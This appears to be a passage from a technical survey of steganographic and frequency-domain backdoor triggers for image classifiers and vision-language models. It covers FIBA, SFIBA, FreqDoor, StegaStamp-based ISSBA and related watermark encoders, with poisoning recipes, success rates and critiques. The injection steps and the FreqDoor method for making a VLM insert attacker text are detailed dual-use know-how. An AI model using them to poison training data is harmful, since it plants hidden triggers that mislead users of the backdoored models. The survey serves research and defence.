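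A further experiment, with four bytes of text per channel, supports this reading. As the poisoning rate rose from 1 to 5 per cent, the attack's success rate rose from 22.78 to 98.22 per cent when all three channels carried the trigger, and from 12.78 to 70.56 per cent when only one did. The poisoning rate must therefore be chosen carefully if the backdoor is to require the trigger in all channels. At 3 per cent, the rate used in the main tests, the longer text gave a success rate of 80.56 per cent with three channels and 39.44 per cent with one. This was a poorer separation than the two-byte text had achieved, and Xue and colleagues don't explain why.

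Using only the red and blue channels, the N-to-One attack succeeded on 86.65 per cent of images that carried both triggers and about 14 per cent of those that carried only one. The N-to-N attack, using red and green, had success rates of 93.61 and 93.89 per cent.

To pick the right target in the N-to-N version, the network must identify which channel contains the trigger. It does not need to distinguish one text from another, and Xue and colleagues did not test whether it can. Parasite, an attack on image generators described in a later section, also uses DCT embedding.

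### Fourier and wavelet triggers

The Fourier transform also breaks an image into waves, but it records two numbers for each wave, its strength (amplitude) and its position (phase). Phase holds most of an image's layout, so an attacker can alter the amplitudes without much changing how the objects look.

In *FIBA*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2021) wrote the trigger into the frequency coefficients of medical images. They used an everyday photograph as the trigger image and blended 15 per cent of its low-frequency amplitudes into each medical image, whose phase they left unchanged. On 25,331 pictures of skin lesions, a 10 per cent poisoning rate gave an attack success rate of 99.53 per cent. The backdoored model's accuracy on clean images was 85.43 per cent, compared with 86.15 per cent for a clean model.

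Feng and colleagues worried that amplitudes from other photographs might also set off the backdoor, so they added training examples blended with other photographs and kept the correct labels. The blend contains no extractable message, because the stego image alone does not show which part of an amplitude came from which picture.

A wavelet transform splits an image into a smaller, coarser copy and separate layers of horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, blended the coarse copy of a trigger image into aerial photographs at a strength of 40 per cent and discarded the trigger's fine detail. This method also adds a pattern without encoding a message. With 30 per cent of the training set poisoned, one common network misclassified 88.76 per cent of triggered images on a small dataset and 97.56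 per cent on a larger one. These success rates include all wrong answers, even those the network would have given without the trigger, so they are not comparable with the others in this section.

In *FRIB*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2022) hide a recoverable message in the form of a picture. They start with a correctly labelled image of the target class and adjust it so that a network's internal response to it resembles the response to a triggered image of another class. They then embed that triggered image as a watermark to strengthen the features lost in the adjustment.

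The embedding divides the cover image into four interleaved quarter-size images, applies a wavelet transform to each, and takes coefficients from the same position in two of them. If *V* is the average of the pair and *w* the watermark value, the method sets them to *V*(1 + α*w*) and *V*(1 − α*w*), where α is the watermark's strength. A recipient who knows α and which pairs to compare can then calculate

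$$\frac{V_1-V_2}{V_1+V_2}=\alpha w$$

and recover *w* without the cover image. Where the two coefficients already differ too much, the method leaves them alone, so the watermark can have gaps. On MNIST, a poisoning rate of 1.16 per cent was enough for a success rate of 100 per cent.

A trigger that people cannot see in an image may be obvious in the image's frequency spectrum. *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (2023) criticizes both FIBA and FTrojan for this weakness, and a later section covers detectors that exploit it.

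### A separate trigger for every class

The multi-channel attack can have at most three targets, one for each colour channel. In *SFIBA*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to every class in the dataset by using position as well as colour. They also criticised the earlier attack's triggers as too visible. In their method, each class gets one small square of the image in one of the three channels. A CIFAR-10 image fits four squares of 8 by 8 pixels with gaps between them, so the three channels provide 12 triggers for ten classes. Traffic signs enlarged to 64 by 64 pixels have room for 48 triggers, and 256 by 256 photographs for 300.

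The injection takes several steps:

1. Apply a Fourier transform to the chosen square and to a trigger image, and set aside the square's phase.
2. Treat the square's amplitudes as a picture and apply a wavelet transform to them twice. Add a multiple *K* of the trigger's diagonal detail to the square's diagonal detail.
3. Write the result as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. Keep the new strengths but put back the clean square's own patterns.
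4. Invert the wavelet and Fourier transforms to get pixels again.
5. Apply a wavelet transform to those pixels and keep the change only in the horizontal detail or only in the vertical detail. Neighbouring squares use different directions.
6. Adjust *K* until the PSNR of the whole image falls between 40 and 42 dB, if possible.

Steps 2 and 3 make the trigger depend on the contents of the square, so its pixel pattern is sample-specific, but its position is fixed and it encodes no message.

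The attacker only has to supply training data. Yin and colleagues poisoned 3 per cent of CIFAR-10 and of GTSRB and 2.5 per cent of a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They divided the poisoned images equally among the classes, which came to about 27 images per type of traffic sign in GTSRB. Average success rates were between 99.24 and 99.94 per cent on two types of network per dataset, even when random shifts and rotations during training moved the triggers. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 1.54 percentage points. An earlier attack with several targets, also limited to supplying training data, had success rates of 60.78 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 14.02 per cent on GTSRB with one of those networks.

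Yin and colleagues offer a proof that a faint trigger stops working when it is moved to a part of the image where it never appeared in training. The proof is loose, because it treats the trigger as too faint to matter in its new position but strong enough to determine the network's output in the old one. The experiments are better evidence. Convolutional networks can respond to a pattern wherever it appears, as the moving texture trigger in the previous section showed, but here the network fits the training labels better if it takes position into account.

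They also tested the method with parts removed. Without the Fourier step, the average success rate on CIFAR-10 dropped to 10.1 per cent, about chance. Removing the wavelet step from the amplitudes, along with several later refinements, left success rates of 21.2 to 48.2 per cent. The restriction to horizontal or vertical detail mattered much less. Without it and the automatic adjustment of *K*, every class still had a success rate of at least 97.4 per cent.

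SFIBA's trigger may not be as invisible as claimed. Its PSNR averaged between 40.25 and 40.75 dB, about the same as FTrojan's, but FTrojan spreads its change over the whole picture, while SFIBA concentrates the same total error in one channel of one small square. If the PSNR covers the whole image, as the adjustment procedure implies, the typical change inside the square is about 16 levels on CIFAR-10 and about 90 on the ImageNet photographs, where the square takes up 0.22 per cent of the area. Few people would notice such a spot at a glance, but someone who enlarged the picture might.

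### FreqDoor

*FreqDoor* (Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan, 2026) extends the Fourier method to vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and text and answer in text. Much as in FIBA, the attacker mixes some of a trigger image's amplitudes into the clean image and keeps the clean image's phase. The attacker does not change the user's question or instruction.

A typical VLM has an image encoder, a language model, and a smaller projector that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. FreqDoor trains only the projector, using 60 per cent clean and 40 per cent poisoned examples. This poisoning rate is far higher than the classifier attacks need, and the attacker must control training to achieve it.

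For a poisoned image, the training answer is a normal caption or reply with the attacker's chosen text inserted. Besides the usual penalty for predicting the wrong next word, training includes a term that rewards predictions close in meaning to the training answer, so that the rest of the reply still describes the picture. Prodhan and colleagues count an attack as successful when the inserted text appears. They tested three older open models on two captioning datasets, Flickr8k and COCO, and two sets of questions about images, VQAv2 and OK-VQA:

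| Model | Flickr8k | COCO | VQAv2 | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 99.6% | 89.3% | 99.6% | 98.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.8% | 83.6% | 92.4% | 85.9% |
| LLaVA | 98.4% | 54.5% | 79.6% | 89.6% |

With the inserted text removed, answers about triggered images were nearly as good as answers about clean ones. On VQAv2, BLIP-2 scored 55.99 per cent on triggered images and 56.11 per cent on clean ones. Both scores come from the backdoored model, so they do not show how much ability it lost when the backdoor was added.

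The image contains the trigger, a shift in frequency amplitudes, but not the text the attacker wants the model to produce. The model learned during training to produce that text when the shift appears, so the attacker would have to retrain it to get a different sentence.

The trigger is also fairly strong. By default, the trigger image supplies 15 per cent of the amplitude, which gives a PSNR of about 27.7 dB, or a typical change of about ten levels per pixel. When Prodhan and colleagues cut the share to 5 per cent without retraining, PSNR rose to about 33 dB, but the success rate fell to between 20.4 and 31.6 per cent. Raising the share to 25 per cent increased BLIP-2's success rate from 89.6 to 99.2 per cent and reduced PSNR to about 24 dB.

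When FreqDoor's trigger was restricted to one band of frequencies, the low band alone succeeded on 50.4 to 56.0 per cent of images, and neither the middle nor the high band succeeded on more than 4 per cent. This result is not directly comparable with Wang and colleagues' apparently opposite finding, because the tests differed. FTrojan made a change of equal size at every frequency and trained a network on each. FreqDoor takes its changes from a real photograph, which has little energy outside the low band, so its middle-band trigger changed images much less (PSNR 45.6 dB) than its low-band trigger (29.2 dB). The FreqDoor test also used models that had already learned the full trigger, so it does not rule out that a VLM could learn a middle-frequency trigger if trained on one.

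Ordinary processing also weakened the trigger, despite its reliance on low frequencies. After JPEG compression, the success rate on Flickr8k dropped to 64.0 per cent for BLIP-2 and 53.2 per cent for LLaVA. After blurring, it was 75.9 per cent for InstructBLIP but only 8.5 per cent for LLaVA.

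## Neural networks that hide and recover a string in an image

In the attacks described so far, a person designed the rule that writes the trigger. Since 2017, researchers have also trained neural networks to find such a rule, mostly for invisible watermarks. These watermarks record a picture's owner or origin and must survive ordinary handling. Backdoor researchers later used one of these networks, StegaStamp, to poison classifiers, and used other watermark encoders to attack image editors.

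### Training an encoder and a decoder together

The encoder is a network that takes a cover image *x* and a message *m* of *L* bits and produces a stego image *x′*. The decoder is a second network that takes only *x′* and produces an estimate of the message, *m′*. Nobody specifies how to write a 0 or a 1. Both networks begin with random weights, and training adjusts them together, over many pictures with random messages, to reduce a loss such as

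$$\text{loss}=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x'_i-x_i)^2}_{\text{image fidelity}}+\lambda\,\underbrace{\frac1L\sum_{j=1}^{L}(m'_j-m_j)^2}_{\text{message recovery}}.$$

The image term is the mean squared error from the PSNR formula, so a smaller value means a higher PSNR. It conflicts with the message term. If the encoder returned the cover unchanged, the image term would be zero, but the decoder could recover the bits no better than chance. Painting the bits over the picture as black and white squares would bring the message term to zero but ruin the picture. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms during training.

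Training traces each wrong bit back through the decoder to the pixels that caused it, and from there to the encoder's weights. This works only if every step is differentiable, meaning roughly that a small change in its input produces a small, calculable change in its output.

### A picture inside a picture

Baluja (2017), in *Hiding Images in Plain Sight*, hid a full colour photograph inside another of the same size. His system has three networks. One prepares the secret picture, for instance by picking out its edges, another merges the result with the cover, and the last recovers the secret from the stego image. With *c* and *s* for the cover and the secret picture, and *c′* and *s′* for the stego image and the recovered secret, the loss is

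$$\lVert c-c'\rVert+\beta\lVert s-s'\rVert.$$

Changing β shows the conflict in numbers. The table gives the average error per colour value, in brightness levels, next to a simple alternative that writes the four highest bits of the secret over the four lowest bits of the cover:

| Method | Error in the cover | Error in the recovered secret |
|---|---|---|
| Networks, β = 0.75 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Networks, β = 1.00 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
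| Networks, β = 1.25 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Four-bit replacement | 5.4 | 4.0 |

The networks beat bit replacement on both measures except at β = 1.25, where they distort the cover more. During training, Baluja added a little noise that sometimes flipped the lowest bit, so that the networks could not rely on that bit alone. StegExpose, a toolkit that looks for messages in the lowest bits, did little better than chance on the resulting images.

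The secret picture holds 24 bits per pixel, but the network recovers only an approximate copy. An error of three colour levels is acceptable in a photograph, but a string of text must be recovered exactly because one wrong bit changes a letter.

### HiDDeN and simulated damage

*HiDDeN* (Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues, 2018) hid bits instead of pictures and trained the networks to tolerate damage to the stego image. The encoder first converts the cover into 64 maps of visual features, then attaches a copy of the whole message at every pixel position, so that each later filter has access to all the bits as well as its own patch of the picture. The decoder averages its internal maps over the whole image before it estimates the bits, so it can read a cropped picture. A third network, the adversary, learns to distinguish stego images from covers, and the loss includes a penalty when it succeeds.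 Without the adversary, the stego images had visible flaws.

Zhu and colleagues inserted a "noise layer" between the encoder and decoder to damage the stego image during training. It may blur the image, crop it to 3.5 per cent of its area, or replace some of its pixels with those of the cover image. JPEG compression was harder to include because it rounds frequency coefficients, and rounding is not differentiable. They approximated it by keeping 25 low-frequency coefficients for brightness and nine for each colour channel, and setting the rest to zero.

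After real JPEG compression, a model trained on simulated compression recovered 85 per cent of the bits, while one trained without damage recovered 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Training on simulated compression also made the message more visible, lowering PSNR in the brightness channel from 44.6 dB to about 30 dB. An accuracy of 85 per cent is still too low for text, because if errors are independent, all 30 bits of the message would be correct less than 1 per cent of the time.

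Robustness also reduces capacity. In a version without a noise layer, meant for secret communication, Zhu and colleagues hid 52 bits in each grey patch of 16 by 16 pixels, about one bit for every five pixels, with fewer than one error in 100,000. The robust version hid 30 bits in a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, or one bit for every 546 pixels. Longer messages can make a design of this kind less accurate. In *MetaSeal* (2025), HiDDeN's bit accuracy in larger images fell from 98.7 per cent with 32 bits to around 50 per cent with 512.

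### StegaStamp

Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng (2019) designed *StegaStamp* to let people point a phone at a printed photograph and follow a web link hidden in it. The message therefore had to survive being printed or displayed on a screen and then photographed.

The encoder is a U-Net that takes a 400 by 400 colour image and 100 bits. A U-Net shrinks an image in steps to capture its broad layout, then enlarges it again while restoring fine detail from the earlier steps. The encoder outputs a residual, the pattern of changes to add to the cover image. A separate detector finds the encoded image within the camera's view. The decoder straightens the photographed image, then estimates the 100 bits.

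The loss is a weighted sum of three image penalties and one message penalty. The image penalties are the size of the residual, the LPIPS distance between the cover and stego images, and a score from a critic network, which serves the same purpose as HiDDeN's adversary. The message term penalizes errors in the recovered bits. Tancik and colleagues also increased the penalty for changes near the edges of the image because the encoder had been adding distracting patterns there.

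During training, a series of random distortions stands in for the printer and the camera:

1. Shift each corner by up to 40 pixels, as if the camera were at an angle.
2. Blur the image to imitate a moving or badly focused camera.
3. Change the hue, saturation, brightness and contrast.
4. Add random noise.
5. Apply a differentiable approximation of JPEG compression, at a quality setting between 50 and 100.

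The networks did not converge well when trained with all the distortions and image penalties at once. Tancik and colleagues therefore started training with neither and gradually increased both.

To test the system, researchers printed 105 stego images on three printers, displayed them on three screens, and photographed each version with three cameras, which produced 1,890 captures. The decoder recovered 98.7 per cent of the bits on average. Across the 18 combinations of camera and printer or screen, the average ranged from 95.9 per cent for an office printer and a webcam to 99.8 per cent for a screen and a good camera.

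The geometric distortions mattered most in training. In a test with a consumer printer and a phone camera, a model trained without distortions recovered 49 per cent of the bits, and one trained only on noise, colour changes and compression recovered 51 per cent. A model trained only on perspective changes and blur recovered 89 per cent, and one trained on all the distortions recovered 99 per cent. HiDDeN recovered 65 per cent in the same test.

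Tancik and colleagues acknowledge that people can sometimes see the changes in large smooth areas such as sky. With 100-bit messages, PSNR was 28.5 dB, a typical change of nearly ten levels, compared with about 47 dB for the "Apple" string on CIFAR-10. Models trained for longer messages had lower PSNR, down to 21.8 dB for 200 bits. Jia, Hu and colleagues (*Robust Invisible Hyperlinks in Physical Photographs Based on 3D Rendering Attacks*, 2019) also simulated lighting and reflections and steered the changes towards busy textures, but this gained only 1.4 dB over StegaStamp.

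### From a word to a pattern

Suppose the message is "Hi". In ASCII, H is 72 and i is 105, which gives the bits 01001000 01101001. If the decoder gets only the last bit wrong, the message becomes "Hh". The sender therefore adds check bits that let a program find and repair errors.

A Hamming code, one of the simplest error-correcting codes, adds three check bits to each group of four message bits. The first check bit makes the number of 1s even among itself and message bits 1, 2 and 4. The second does the same for message bits 1, 3 and 4, and the third for 2, 3 and 4.

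| Message bits | Check bits |
|---|---|
| 0100 | 101 |
| 1000 | 110 |
| 0110 | 110 |
| 1001 | 001 |

If the decoder returns the first group as 0000 101, the first and third checks fail and the second holds. Message bit 2 is the only bit in the first and third checks but not in the second, so the program flips it back to 1. "Hi" now needs 28 bits instead of 16, but it can be recovered even with one wrong bit in each group of seven.

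StegaStamp, by Tancik and colleagues, uses a BCH code, which can correct several errors anywhere in the message. The code adds 40 check bits to 56 message bits, filling 96 of the 100 available bits. The 56 message bits hold seven ASCII characters, so "Hi" would be padded with five spaces. StegaStamp recovers the message without error if fewer than five bits are wrong.

The share of messages recovered can be lower than the average bit accuracy of 98.7 per cent. With the office printer and the webcam, a quarter of the captures had an accuracy of 94 per cent or less, which means six or more errors in 100 bits, too many to repair. This hardly matters for a web link, since the phone can keep trying video frames until one decodes correctly.

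The encoder then spreads the bits over the picture. Its first layer turns the 100 bits into three 50 by 50 grids, 7,500 numbers in all, each of which can depend on every bit. The encoder enlarges the grids to 400 by 400, so each number covers a square of 8 by 8 pixels. The U-Net combines the grids with the picture to produce the residual. No single spot holds the letter H, and the decoder stayed accurate when objects covered part of the photograph, although Tancik and colleagues had not trained it to handle covered photographs.

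### Why the pattern changes with the picture

The residual is

$$r(x,m)=E(x,m)-x,$$

where *E* is the encoder. Because the encoder takes the picture as well as the message, "Hi" in a photograph of a beach gives different pixel changes from "Hi" in a photograph of a forest. Training encourages this difference. A change that would stand out in a clear sky costs less in foliage, and the decoder has to separate the message from whatever texture the picture already has. LSB embedding also changes different pixels in different pictures, but there the written bits themselves stay the same.

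An encoder does not need the cover image as input, however. The one in *UDH* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) takes only the secret, here a photograph, and produces a single pattern that can be added to any cover. The stego images had a PSNR of 39.1 dB, compared with 35.9 dB for a similar encoder that also took the cover as input, and the recovered secrets were about equally good.

Adapting to the cover helped when the covers contained strong random noise. The average error in the recovered secret was 5.9 levels for the adaptive encoder and 52.3 for the fixed pattern. When Zhang and colleagues instead brightened the finished stego image by 50 levels, the fixed pattern did far better, with an error of 3.5 levels against 32.4 for the adaptive encoder.

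They also found that the two designs hide pictures in much the same way, as fine, repetitive, high-frequency texture. When they paired the encoder of one design with the decoder of the other, the decoder still recovered the outlines of some hidden pictures. So sample-specific patterns can still have features in common. Because one decoder has to read the message in all the pictures, the stego images share something a network can learn, which makes such encoders useful for triggers.

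Zhu and colleagues tested HiDDeN with steganalysis software. When the software had access to the trained encoder, it distinguished HiDDeN's stego images from cover images with 98 per cent accuracy. When it had only five other encoders, identical in design but trained from different random starting weights, its accuracy was 50 per cent, the same as guessing. Each training run had apparently produced its own way of encoding the string, so the trained weights work somewhat like the secret key in classical steganography.

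### Borrowing a network that already knows images

HiDDeN and StegaStamp learn what natural pictures look like at the same time as they learn to hide bits. Later encoders start from a network that can already produce good pictures. Bui, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *RoSteALS*, used an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, called its latent code, and rebuilds the image from it. They left the autoencoder's weights alone and trained only a decoder for the message and a small secret encoder *F*, with about 300,000 weights. If *z* is the cover's latent code and *G* the half of the autoencoder that rebuilds images, the stego image is

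$$x'=G\big(z+F(m)\big).$$

*F* does not depend on the cover, so a given message always adds the same offset to the latent code. Bui and colleagues also tried giving *F* the cover, but this brought no improvement. The pixel changes still vary somewhat between images, if only because the autoencoder's small reconstruction errors differ for each one. Those errors also limit image quality. On a set of good photographs, the autoencoder alone reached 33.9 dB and RoSteALS reached 32.7 dB. The autoencoder tends to distort small text and faces.

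Under random corruption, RoSteALS recovered 94 per cent of the bits in these photographs and StegaStamp recovered 88 per cent. With error correction, RoSteALS rose to 100 per cent, while StegaStamp fell to 48 per cent because a message with too many errors for the code to correct counts as lost.

When Bui and colleagues lengthened the message from 50 to 200 bits, image quality stayed at about 32.8 dB PSNR, but bit accuracy fell from 97 to 84 per cent. StegaStamp's training instead kept bit accuracy at 95 per cent or higher, and image quality fell as messages grew longer.

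Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) introduced VINE in *Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing*. Its encoder is an adapted image generator, SDXL-Turbo. VINE is meant to keep a 100-bit message readable after editing by other generators, which redraw a picture and so erase most faint patterns. Lu and colleagues found that editors mainly remove middle- and high-frequency patterns, and that blurring does much the same. Because running a full editor during training would take too much memory, they trained VINE to withstand blurring instead. This pushes the message into low frequencies, unlike Zhang and colleagues' hidden pictures.

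When the encoder was a plain U-Net, adding blur during training raised detection after one kind of redrawing from 54.6 to 86.9 per cent but lowered PSNR from 38.2 to 35.9 dB. VINE-B, the version built on the generator, reached 91.0 per cent at 40.5 dB. Another version, VINE-R, had extra training against a real editor.

Lu and colleagues compared these with other watermarks on images of 512 by 512 pixels. In the table, "redrawn" means that a generator added noise to the image and then removed it, and "edited" means that a model called InstructPix2Pix changed the image according to a written request. The last two columns give the share of watermarks that remained detectable at a threshold that wrongly flags one unmarked image in a thousand. DWT-DCT is a hand-designed method based on wavelets and the DCT, and TrustMark is a learned encoder for images of any size.

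| Method | Capacity | PSNR | Detected after redrawing | Detected after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWT-DCT | 30 bits | 40.5 dB | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| StegaStamp | 100 bits | 29.7 dB | 91.1% | 93.7% |
| TrustMark | 100 bits | 41.3 dB | 9.2% | 77.7% |
| VINE-B | 100 bits | 40.5 dB | 91.0% | 96.3% |
| VINE-R | 100 bits | 37.3 dB | 99.7% | 97.5% |

VINE-B matches StegaStamp's robustness with far smaller changes to the image, so a better encoder can improve the trade-off. But detection is much easier than reading text. If unmarked images give random bits, about 66 matching bits out of 100 are enough to pass the detection threshold, while a string with 34 wrong bits is unreadable.

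### Robust watermarks in 2025 and 2026

According to *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), the sequence of encoder, noise layer and decoder is still the dominant design among methods that mark existing images. *Confidential Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) cites Google DeepMind's SynthID-Image as an encoder-decoder watermark in production use. Some of the demand for watermarking comes from the EU's AI Act, which requires synthetic images to be marked in machine-readable form. That requirement was extended to older systems on 2 December 2026.

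Hidden messages have become longer and harder to see. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, list InvisMark, which hides 256 bits at a reported 51 dB, and ChunkySeal, which hides 1,024 bits. Before error correction, these hold 32 and 128 ASCII characters, so a hidden message can now be a whole sentence. In their own tests of openly available encoders, PixelSeal gave the best balance of quality, robustness and computational efficiency. Its training omits the usual pixel-by-pixel image penalty and uses an adversarial network to keep the changes invisible.

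*Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (2026) argues that current encoders use the available space inefficiently, and presents one with about 2.5 times PixelSeal's capacity. But *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) argues that in any scheme that lays the bits out across the picture, more bits leave a smaller area for each, and robustness depends on that area. The square-root rule for the "Apple" string has a similar basis.

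A reliable watermark detector must also avoid false positives. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that TrustMark's error-correcting detectors reported a watermark in 5.9 to 15.3 per cent of unmarked images, depending on the version. They recommend checking for the exact message expected.

Deliberate removal remains the main weakness. Abud and colleagues tested 32 watermarks against 34 kinds of attack and also tried writing a second watermark over the first. Some watermarks that withstood ordinary distortions were highly vulnerable to this overwriting. An attacker can remove others by averaging several marked images, extracting the pattern they share and subtracting it.

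## Triggers made by encoding a string separately into each image

An attacker can poison a classifier by using a watermark encoder to write one string into many training images and giving them all the same false label. Li, Li and colleagues introduced this attack, which later papers call ISSBA, in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2021). They argued that the main defences of the time worked only because all triggered images shared one pattern, and they designed ISSBA to make different pixel changes in each image.

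### How ISSBA poisons a training set

The attacker only supplies training data, and knows nothing about the victim's network or training settings. The attack has five steps:

1. Train an encoder and a decoder together on clean images, using StegaStamp's design and losses.
2. Choose a string to stand for the target class. It can be the name of the class, its number or even a random character.
3. Write the string into some of the training images and change their labels to the target class.
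4. Let the victim train a classifier on the whole set in the normal way.
5. To set off the backdoor, run a new image through the encoder with the same string.

The decoder is used only to make the encoder embed the string in a recoverable form. The victim's classifier receives neither the string as text nor the decoder's output.

Training the encoder and decoder took 7 hours and 35 minutes on ordinary photographs and 3 hours and 40 minutes on faces. Encoding then took about 0.2 seconds per image, so 10,000 poisoned images would take a little over half an hour.

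Li and colleagues also give a formal definition of "sample-specific". If *G* is the procedure that makes a poisoned image and *T*(*G*(*x*)) is the trigger that image contains, the attack is sample-specific when

$$T(G(x_i))\neq T(G(x_j))\quad\text{for every pair of images } x_i\neq x_j .$$

Their counterexample is an older attack in which, they say, the trigger is always the same picture *t*, blended into every image *x* as *G*(*x*) = (1 − λ)*x* + λ*t*.

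The definition depends on what counts as the trigger. For ISSBA, it is the pixel change *G*(*x*) − *x*, which varies with the image. The pixel change in the blended attack, λ(*t* − *x*), also varies, even though the attacker mixes the same picture *t* into each poisoned image. ISSBA likewise encodes the same string each time. The definition also sets no minimum difference, so two triggers that differed in one pixel would count as distinct. A more useful test is whether one image's trigger works on another image, which Li and colleagues also tried.

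### How well it works

The experiments used two datasets. One was a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 200 classes and 100,000 training images. The other was a subset of MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity faces, with 100 people and about 30,000 training images. The poisoning rate was 10 per cent. The table gives clean accuracy and then attack success rate for ResNet-18, a common image classifier:

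| Training data | ImageNet | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.8% / 0.0% | 97.3% / 0.1% |
| BadNets (white square) | 85.9% / 99.7% | 96.0% / 100% |
| The same square blended in at 10% strength | 85.1% / 95.8% | 95.7% / 99.1% |
| ISSBA | 85.5% / 99.5% | 96.5% / 100% |

ISSBA was about as effective as a visible patch and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Attacks on three other target classes, each with its own classifier, had success rates of 99.3 to 100 per cent. The preprint of *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* repeats the main test in an appendix on a different network, VGG-16, with success rates of 98.6 per cent on ImageNet and 100 per cent on faces. A poisoning rate of 2 per cent was enough for more than 95 per cent success on both datasets.

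However, a user could detect the attack by counting the images in each class, without inspecting the images themselves. Each class in the ImageNet subset starts with 500 training images. At a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, the attacker moves nearly 10,000 images into the target class, making it more than twenty times as large as any other. Even at 2 per cent, it is about five times as large.

### Is the trigger invisible?

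The ImageNet results also include two measures of how much each attack changes a picture. The typical change below follows from the PSNR and, like the largest change, is in brightness levels out of 255:

| Attack | PSNR | Typical change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (white square) | 25.6 dB | 13 | 236 |
| Blended square | 45.8 dB | 1.3 | 23 |
| ISSBA | 27.2 dB | 11 | 83 |

ISSBA's typical change is about 16 times as large as the change from overwriting the last bit of every value. On faces, its PSNR was slightly better, at 28.7 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of about nine levels. These figures are close to the 28.5 dB of StegaStamp, whose encoder ISSBA uses, so the attack's changes are about as visible as StegaStamp's.

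PSNR overstates the advantage of the blended square because the square covers only 0.8 per cent of the picture. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the square scores better, but say it is still quite obvious on a dark background and that their own images look natural.

They base this on examples and report no test with human viewers. ISSBA spreads its changes over the whole image and fits them to the content. An error of 11 levels is easy to miss in fur or foliage. It may show in a clear sky, as StegaStamp's designers found. "Hard to notice" describes the trigger better than "invisible". Anyone with the original picture could find the changes at once by comparing the two.

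### What did the classifier learn?

According to Li and colleagues, the classifier learns a mapping from the string to the target label. A simpler possibility is that the encoder leaves similar marks in every picture, such as a faint texture, whatever string it writes, and the classifier learns to detect those marks.

Every poisoned image contains the same string and has passed through the same encoder, and neither is true of any clean image. If *E*(*x*, *m*) is the encoder's output for image *x* and string *m*, the attacker supplies only *E*(*x*, *m*\*) for one chosen string *m*\*. A classifier that responds to *E*(*x*, *m*) for any *m* therefore fits the training data just as well as one that responds only to *m*\*.

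Li and colleagues ran several tests that bear on this. The table lists them with two further tests that they do not report but that would help to answer the question:

| Test | Success on ImageNet | Success on faces |
|---|---|---|
| Normal attack | 99.5% | 100% |
| Trigger taken from a different image | 23.3% | 98.1% |
| String encoded into random noise | 100% | 99.9% |
| Encoder trained on the other dataset | 99.4% | 99.5% |
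| Same encoder, different string | not reported | not reported |
| Different encoder at test time, same string | not reported | not reported |

In the swapped-trigger test, the string was encoded into one image and the resulting pixel changes were added to a different image. On ImageNet this succeeded only 23.3 per cent of the time, so the pattern usually has to suit the image it is added to. But a clean classifier almost never gives the target label, so the patterns must also have something in common.

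On faces, the swapped triggers worked almost every time. Li and colleagues suggest this is because facial features are similar. They had also aligned and cropped the photographs so that eyes and mouths were in roughly the same places, and the encoder may have changed each one in much the same way. The face triggers meet the formal definition of "sample-specific", but an attacker could copy one onto nearly any other face.

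Neither result shows whether the classifier responds to the string or to the marks the encoder leaves. Moving the pixel changes to an image they were not made for could damage both. Running the decoder on the swapped ImageNet images could tell us more. If the decoder could still read the string in images the classifier no longer responded to, the classifier must have been relying on something else. Li and colleagues do not report this test.

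The noise images had a random value at every pixel, so the backdoor does not depend on recognisable objects. Encoded photographs from another collection, COCO, worked equally well, with success rates of 100 and 99.9 per cent. This range is useful to an attacker, but the images again combined the original string with the original encoder. There is also no figure for noise without the trigger. A classifier has to put meaningless images in some class, and if it already tended to put noise in the target class, the result would be weak evidence of the trigger's effect.

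To test reusing an encoder, which saves the attacker several hours of training, Li and colleagues trained an encoder on one of the two datasets and used it to poison the other. They then trained a new classifier on the poisoned images and tested it with the same encoder, so the classifier could learn whatever marks that encoder left. Testing whether the backdoor depends on a particular encoder would require running the same classifier on images made with a different one.

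The most direct test would keep the same encoder and classifier and change only the string. If a wrong string still triggered the backdoor, the classifier would be responding to marks the encoder leaves whatever the string. If it didn't, the hidden bits would matter, although the classifier might still detect them only as a texture and not as letters. Changing one bit, then five, then twenty would show how closely the string had to match.

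Earlier work suggests that encoders may leave general marks in the images they produce. Steganalysis software with access to the trained HiDDeN encoder could recognise that encoder's images without reading the messages, and the UDH study found similar textures even in the output of two encoders with different designs.

In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, discussed below, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025) describe the encoder and the target string together as the secret key to the backdoor. If the encoder's general marks are enough to set off the backdoor, the string adds no secrecy. Anyone with the encoder could set it off with any text, and an image innocently watermarked with the same encoder would set it off by accident.

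An attacker could probably make the classifier rely on the string by adding training images that carry other strings and keep their true labels, a step adapted from FIBA, the attack on medical images. The classifier could then no longer fit the data just by detecting that an image had been through the encoder.

*GhostEncoder* (2023) applies ISSBA's idea to self-supervised learning, in which a network learns to represent images without labels and others then build classifiers on top of it. There is no target label to encode, so the string can be anything, as long as it is the same in every backdoored image.

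GhostEncoder also describes training its watermark encoder and decoder on a single string. A decoder that always has to produce the same string can memorise it and ignore the image. Training then does little to make the encoder embed anything, and any marks it leaves may be unrelated to the text. StegaStamp avoids this by training on random messages.

This kind of trigger may work less well in self-supervised learning. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self supervised Learning* (2025) reports that ISSBA and two other faint triggers were less effective there than in supervised training.

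### A hidden code that selects a person

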